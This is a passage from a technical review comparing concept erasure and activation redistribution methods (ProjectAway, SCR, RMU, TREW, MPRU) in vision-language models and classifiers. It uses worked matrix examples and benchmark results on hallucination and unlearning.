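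Removing the system attention without giving it to other tokens had little effect. On HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions that includes optical illusions, accuracy was 45.6% without either edit, 45.7% with removal, and 53.3% with redistribution. Proportional redistribution multiplies every remaining weight by the same factor, $1/(1-\alpha_s)$, so within a single attention head the outputs of the two edits point in the same direction and differ only in length. The longer output changes the residual stream more, so it can affect an answer without adding new content.

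Giving all the system attention to the question raised HallusionBench accuracy to 58.0%, compared with 51.5% when it all went to the image. Always answering "no" would also score about 58%, but the share of question pairs with both answers right rose from 9.8% to 23.3%, and a constant answer would get no pairs right. These experiments cover yes-or-no answers, mostly from LLaVA models, so they don't show whether attention redistribution would improve captions.

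### Very large activations that barely affect the answer

SCR treats length as a rough guide to how much a patch matters. In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing the largest values, called massive visual activations or spikes. In a spike, a few entries of an image token's hidden state reach at least a thousand times the typical size. Ten of the 25 models they examined produced spikes, usually in deeper layers. The spikes tended to occur in the tokens least similar to the rest of the image.

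A spike forms when the input to a particular feed-forward layer points in a specific direction. Removing the component along that direction from the layer's input by projection, without directly editing the residual stream, eliminated the spikes in six of the ten models on ordinary POPE images and reduced them by 45% to 81% in the other four.

In eight of the models, 1,599 of 1,600 POPE answers stayed the same. The reported rates imply that only about 610 of those runs had a spike to begin with and about 100 still had one afterwards, so removing about 500 spikes changed at most one answer. Creating spikes also had little effect. In one example, the researchers changed each pixel value by no more than 1/255 of its range, and the largest activation rose from 204 to 19,628 times the typical size. The model still answered "cheese", although judging importance by length alone would have made one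 patch seem far more important than before.

The other two models were more sensitive. After the edit, Molmo2-8B produced the same caption for 53% of images and Pixtral-12B for 13%. Removing a random direction left 88% and 63% of their captions unchanged, respectively, so the larger effect was specific to the spikes' direction. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open what the spikes do. These results don't directly test SCR's assumption, because none of the ten models is among the seven in the SCR experiments and SCR edits mostly earlier layers.

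The results agree with those of Neo and colleagues, who replaced unusually long image tokens in LLaVA and found that few descriptions changed. They also point to a practical risk for methods like SCR. *Revealing and Enhancing Core Visual Regions* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that methods that strengthen a model's internal signals are often vulnerable to attention sinks. SCR leaves out the border patches, which protects it against sinks at the edge of the image, but a sink elsewhere could still become a source and spread uninformative content to its neighbours.

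*To Sink or Not to Sink* found, however, that some image tokens already have unusually large norms when they leave the vision encoder, and that these tokens carry high-level information about the picture. A token's norm therefore doesn't show whether SCR is copying a useful summary of the image or something the model hardly uses.

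## How erasure and redistribution compare

ProjectAway edits each image token separately, along a direction that represents one object, whereas SCR mixes tokens with their neighbours and uses no such direction.

Matrices make this difference exact. Let $H$ have one row for each token's hidden state, and let $t$ be a unit vector for the unwanted concept. If projection applies to every token, the two edits are

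$$H' = H(I - \alpha\,tt^\top) \quad \text{(projection)}, \qquad H' = MH \quad \text{(redistribution)}.$$

In the running example, where the first token is the source and the other two are its neighbours,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1/1.1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The column $Ht$ lists each token's concept component. Projection with $\alpha = 1$ sets this column to zero. Redistribution changes it to $MHt$, which is zero only if $Ht$ was already zero, because $M$ has an inverse for any choice of patches. No patch is both a source and a neighbour, so with the sources listed first, $M$ is triangular and has no zeros on its diagonal. An SCR step therefore can't delete a concept from the image tokens.

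The table compares the main operations. KVW stands for the neuron-shrinking methods, and attention redistribution is the method of Chan and colleagues.

| Operation | Aim | What it edits | Concept component | Activation mass | Reversible? | Test it must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, $\alpha = 1$ | Hide a named concept | Image tokens at one layer | Becomes zero | Falls | Yes, by switching it off | Probes can't find the concept in the edited or later states |
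| Projection, $\alpha > 1$ | Hide a named concept | Image tokens at one layer | Changes sign | Rises if $\alpha > 2$ | Yes, by switching it off | Probes can't find the concept in the edited or later states |
| Misdirection (RMU) | Forget a subject | Weights | Forget-set states move towards one point | Usually rises | With the original weights, or partly by relearning | Probes and relearning recover no more than from a retrained model |
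| Shrinking neurons (KVW) | Forget a subject | Weights | Layers add less of it | Can rise or fall | Yes, by rescaling, unless the factor is zero | Probes and relearning recover no more than from a retrained model |
| SCR | Reduce invented objects | Image tokens in early layers | Spreads to neighbours | Rises by about half | Yes, by switching it off | Fewer invented objects without more missed ones |
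| Attention redistribution | Change which tokens the model relies on | Attention weights | Not targeted | Can rise or fall | Yes, by switching it off | Fewer invented objects without more missed ones |

Activation mass can rise under both erasure and redistribution, so it doesn't distinguish them. Erasure methods also differ from one another. Activation vectors keep abnormal lengths under RMU but not under ELM, the method Samin and colleagues cite as their example of knowledge erasure.

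### The three tokens after normalisation

The next table shows the results of four edits to the tokens $(3, 4)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The last column gives the summed concept component after root-mean-square normalisation without the learned factors. In two dimensions, this normalisation gives every non-zero vector a length of $\sqrt{2}$.

| Edit | First token | Second token | Third token | Mass | Concept component | Component after normalisation |
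|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 7 | 4 | 2.26 |
| Projection, $\alpha = 1$ | (0, 4) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection, $\alpha = 3.5$ | (−7.5, 4) | (−2.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 12 | −10 | −2.66 |
| Redistribution | (2.73, 3.64) | (1.3, 0.4) | (0.3, 1.4) | 7.34 | 4.33 | 2.50 |
| Halving every vector | (1.5, 2) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 3.5 | 2 | 2.26 |

Halving the vectors leaves the next block's input unchanged, even though it seems to remove half of the concept. The edit still has a delayed effect because the residual stream keeps the shorter vectors. Suppose the block adds $(0, 2)$ to the first token. The original token becomes $(3, 6)$, with a ratio of concept component to length of 0.45. The halved token becomes $(1.5, 4)$, with a ratio of 0.35.

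Projection changes more than the component it removes. The first token goes from $(3, 4)$ to $(0, 4)$, and its normalised second coordinate rises from 1.13 to 1.41. Deleting one direction therefore strengthens everything else in the token. If the concept component makes up a fraction $r$ of the token's length, normalisation multiplies the other coordinates by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + (1-\alpha)^2 r^2}}$$

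relative to their normalised values before the edit. For the first token, $r = 0.6$, so the factor is 1.25 at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 3.5$ it is 0.59, which means that overshooting weakens the rest of the token. Both effects become small when the concept takes up little of the vector. With $r = 0.1$, the other coordinates rise by 0.5% at $\alpha = 1$ and fall by 2.5% at $\alpha = 3.5$.

An experiment by Samin and colleagues suggests that length matters in a real model despite normalisation. They multiplied all of Chameleon-7B's image tokens by one constant, chosen to match the 51% rise in total length that SCR causes. The reported hallucination rate fell from 19.5% to 17.2%, while SCR lowered it to 13.5%. Longer image tokens change direction less when later blocks add to them, which may explain the improvement. The researchers conclude that redistribution rather than amplification drives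 SCR's gains. But amplification alone achieved 38% of SCR's reduction, and they write that separating the two effects remains an open problem.

### Attention has to add up to one

Erasure and redistribution are also hard to separate in attention. Attention weights add up to one, so deleting a token redistributes its share among the others, as the method of Chan and colleagues does with system tokens. Even an ablation meant to disable an attention head can leave the total unchanged. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted text, the ablated heads give equal weight to every token up to and including the current one. At the tenth token, for example, each of the ten tokens gets a weight of 0.1.

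Projecting out a concept can shift attention in the same way. Suppose a query matches the concept, so that each token's attention score equals its normalised concept component. The three tokens then get 31%, 55% and 13% of the attention. After projection with $\alpha = 1$, all three scores are zero, so the tokens get equal attention. The third token's share rises from 13% to 33%, although the edit didn't change that token. Redistribution raises that share to 18%.

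Both edits spread the attention, but only projection keeps the concept out of the attention output. If the values are also the normalised tokens, the output's concept component is 1.05 before any edit, 1.01 after redistribution and zero after projection.

### Later layers can compensate

Removing part of a model's computation often changes the answer less than expected because later parts make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it in text-only models by replacing one attention head's output with its output on unrelated text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but replacing its output lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3.

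For many heads in the later layers, the model partly compensated when the head was removed, but the amount of this self-repair varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the model overcorrected and predicted the right word more strongly without the head.

Normalisation causes some of this repair. Suppose that nothing after the head can respond except the final normalisation. Let $z$ be the original score of the correct word, $d$ the change in the head's direct contribution, and $S$ and $S'$ the normalisation factors before and after the ablation. The score then changes by

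$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)z + \frac{S}{S'}\,d.$$

With $z = 10$, $d = -0.5$ and $S/S' = 1.02$, the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Removing the head made the vector slightly shorter, so normalisation amplified everything that remained, just as it did in the projected token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for 30% of self-repair and note that it works the same way with RMSNorm. Some feed-forward neurons also contribute to self-repair, because they normally cancel part of the head's output and cancel less when the head is gone.

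Another attention layer can also compensate for one that has been altered. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of attention layer 18 in a text-only model with seven billion parameters. Layer 20 then contributed more to the predicted word, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They leave open whether layer 20 only raises the word's score or also rebuilds the missing features. This matters for erasure because rebuilt features would mean that the information had returned to the hidden states.

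These experiments removed heads and layers, not concepts, and none involved images. Self-repair could help explain why ProjectAway left most real objects in LLaVA's captions. The objects may also have remained because text tokens, which ProjectAway doesn't edit, held copies of the information. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by tracking the concept in both image and text tokens after the edit.

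### Where the answers go after forgetting

Forgetting also redistributes a model's outputs. A classifier that can no longer output "willow tree" must still give a picture of a willow some label. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) report that after a classifier unlearned that class, apparently with their own method, TREW, it labelled 25% of willow pictures as palm trees, 17% as forest and 14% as oak trees.

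Retraining produces similar shifts. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained without automobiles mostly calls them trucks. In a test for this shift, a small classifier trained to recognise trucks from the model's truck score alone accepted 90% of automobile pictures with retrained models, but only 17% after gradient ascent, 10% after SCRUB and 7% after SalUn. These three methods stop the model from answering "automobile", but its outputs still differ from those of a model that never learned the class, and that difference can reveal which class the developer removed.

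TREW tries to imitate the retrained model's answers. It first removes the forgotten class and rescales the other probabilities, then gives more weight to similar classes:

$$q(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{\beta s_y} \quad \text{for } y \ne y_f, \qquad q(y_f) = 0.$$

Here $p$ is the original model's output, $y_f$ the forgotten class, $s_y$ the similarity of class $y$ to $y_f$, and $\beta$ the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the forgotten class is automobile, and a picture of one gets 0.90 for automobile, 0.06 for truck and 0.04 for ship. Removing automobile and rescaling gives 0.60 for truck and 0.40 for ship. If the similarity term doubles truck's weight relative to ship's, the target becomes 0.75 for truck and 0.25 for ship. Training moves the model towards this target.

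With $\beta = 10$, the small classifier accepted 82% of the automobiles as trucks, compared with 47% at $\beta = 0$. At $\beta = 20$ it accepted 99%, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues describe the higher acceptance rate as stronger robustness, but it exceeds the rate for the retrained model, which is their own standard.

Moving to the nearest label is harmless for trees, but it could be harmful for people, because a vision-language model that did this with a forgotten face might name someone who looks similar.

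### A filter that projects and redistributes

*MPRU* (Peng, Gunamardi and colleagues, 2025) combines erasure and redistribution in a classifier's output. It leaves the model unchanged and adds a filter that removes one class from the probabilities and shares its score among the others.

The filter starts from $\bar c$, the average output for pictures of the forgotten class. For a new picture with output $c$, it subtracts the part of $c$ that lies along $\bar c$. Let $c_f$ be the forgotten class's probability, $c_r$ the list of the other probabilities, and $a$ the forgotten class's entry after projection. The final output is

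$$c' = \frac{1}{c_f + 1 - a}\left(c_f\,w + \frac{1-a}{1-c_f}\,c_r\right),$$

where the entries of $w$ add up to one and determine how the remaining classes share the forgotten score. The paper derives $w$ by projecting $\bar c$ itself, but $\bar c$ has no part perpendicular to itself, so that calculation gives only zeros. The accompanying explanation suggests using the other entries of $\bar c$ without projection.

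With that correction, suppose the average willow picture gets 0.15 for palm, 0.05 for oak and 0.80 for willow. The shares are then $w = (0.75, 0.25)$. For a picture with an output of $(0.10, 0.10, 0.80)$, projection leaves $a \approx 0.006$, and the filter returns about 0.61 for palm and 0.39 for oak. Plain rescaling would return 0.50 for each. The filter favours palm because the model's average output for willow pictures is higher for palm than for oak. Projection contributes only the number $a$, so the filter mostly redistributes.

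On CIFAR-10, the filter's accuracy on the remaining classes was within 1.4 percentage points of a retrained model's. Applying the filter took about 0.009 seconds, compared with 201 seconds for retraining. For pictures of the forgotten class, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the retrained model's output and the filter's was 0.67 to 0.95, depending on the class. For the original model's output, it was 10.3 to 14.4. Any filter that blocks the forgotten label would remove much of this difference, because the original model puts most of its probability on that label and the retrained model can't give it. The tables don't include plain rescaling as a comparison.

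Peng and colleagues present the filter as unlearning, but it leaves the hidden states and weights unchanged, so anyone who can bypass it gets the original answer back. The method also relies on a fixed list of classes, whereas a vision-language model can describe a forgotten person in many ways.

### Comparing ProjectAway and SCR on hallucination

The only task on which researchers have tested both ProjectAway and SCR is reducing invented objects, and both teams used LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table gives their CHAIR-S scores. ProjectAway's results are for the version that chose objects by internal confidence instead of human annotations.

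| | ProjectAway | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| COCO images | 500 | 3,000 |
| Text generation | Beam search | Greedy |
| CHAIR-S before | 52.4 | 10.2 |
| CHAIR-S after | 42.0 | 5.9 |
| Reduction in points | 10.4 | 4.3 |
| Relative reduction | 20% | 42% |

(The headings of the two CHAIR columns seem to be swapped in the ProjectAway results. The values here follow the pattern in the paper's main experiment.)

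ProjectAway has the larger reduction in percentage points and SCR the larger relative reduction, but neither ranking is meaningful because the unedited model made errors in five times as many captions in one study as in the other. Jiang and colleagues asked for detailed descriptions, which give a model many chances to invent objects. The studies also differ in which other models they tested.

Both papers compare their method with OPERA, which penalises certain attention patterns during beam search, but their results still aren't directly comparable because they come from different tests. ProjectAway's score on CHAIR-S, which uses captions, was 2.8 points lower than OPERA's. SCR's reported hallucination rate on adversarial POPE, which uses yes-or-no questions, was 3.1 points lower than OPERA's. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same images with the same prompt, caption length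 and method of generating text, and count the real objects that each caption mentions.

### A caution about yes-or-no questions

Yes-or-no tests can misrepresent what a model has recognised. *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked whether pictures contained a lamp. It answered yes for all 39 pictures without a lamp and for every picture with one.

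The hidden states did distinguish objects that were present from those that weren't. The evidence comes from a Jacobian lens, a technique from Anthropic that measures how a small change at one layer affects the words the model is likely to produce, averaged over many inputs. At the image tokens, the lens ranks the 32,000 vocabulary entries. The median rank was 16 for objects in the picture, 111 for absent objects that the question mentioned, and 430 for absent objects that it didn't. The ordinary logit lens showed the same order, so the finding doesn't depend on the Jacobian lens.

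The model could also use this information. When asked which of two objects was in the picture, it answered correctly in 75 of 78 trials, or 77 if "Dalmatian" counts as "dog". Guessing would get about 39 right. The author concludes that a bias towards "yes" outweighed the evidence from the image.

This is a small experiment by one author on one model. The question came before the image, so the image tokens could draw on the word "lamp". The 100% rate of false "yes" answers is also far above the 11.8% to 18.8% that Samin and colleagues report for the same model on POPE's three sets of questions. The wording and order of the prompt may explain part of the gap. If so, they can affect the result more than either editing method does.

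POPE scores are therefore weak evidence about what an edit does to the image tokens. An erasure method could remove every trace of a lamp from those tokens, and the model might still answer "yes" when asked whether the image contains one. Forced-choice questions and captions would test this better.

The same post also shows that an edit along one direction can leave many of an object's features intact. Swapping the "dog" and "cat" directions in the hidden states made the model describe a Dalmatian as a cat with black and white spots. Hiding which animal was in the picture would require editing the spots as well.

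### Which method suits which purpose

Redistribution can't fulfil a deletion request. If a person asks a developer to remove their address from a model, mixing image patches leaves the address in the weights, and anyone can still ask for it using the person's name. SCR doesn't run when there is no image. The developer needs to edit the weights, then test the edited model against one that never learned the address.

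Erasure requires a specified target. ProjectAway needs the object's name, linear erasure needs labelled examples and RMU needs a forget set. A developer who wants a model to invent fewer objects usually can't predict which ones it will invent. The model's internal confidence can help choose which objects to erase for each picture, but redistribution doesn't require a target. On AMBER, a benchmark that separates types of hallucination, SCR lowered errors about objects by 4.8 points on average, but those about attributes by only 2.0 and those about relations between objects by 0.9. SCR is therefore less suitable when the main problem is a wrong colour or position.

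Projection suits the narrower case where someone already knows that a particular object in a caption is false. A developer could also use both methods in LLaVA, with SCR in layers 0 to 11 and ProjectAway at layer 19. SCR might spread a false trace to more patches first, but ProjectAway checks every image token and could still subtract it. Neither paper tests the combination.
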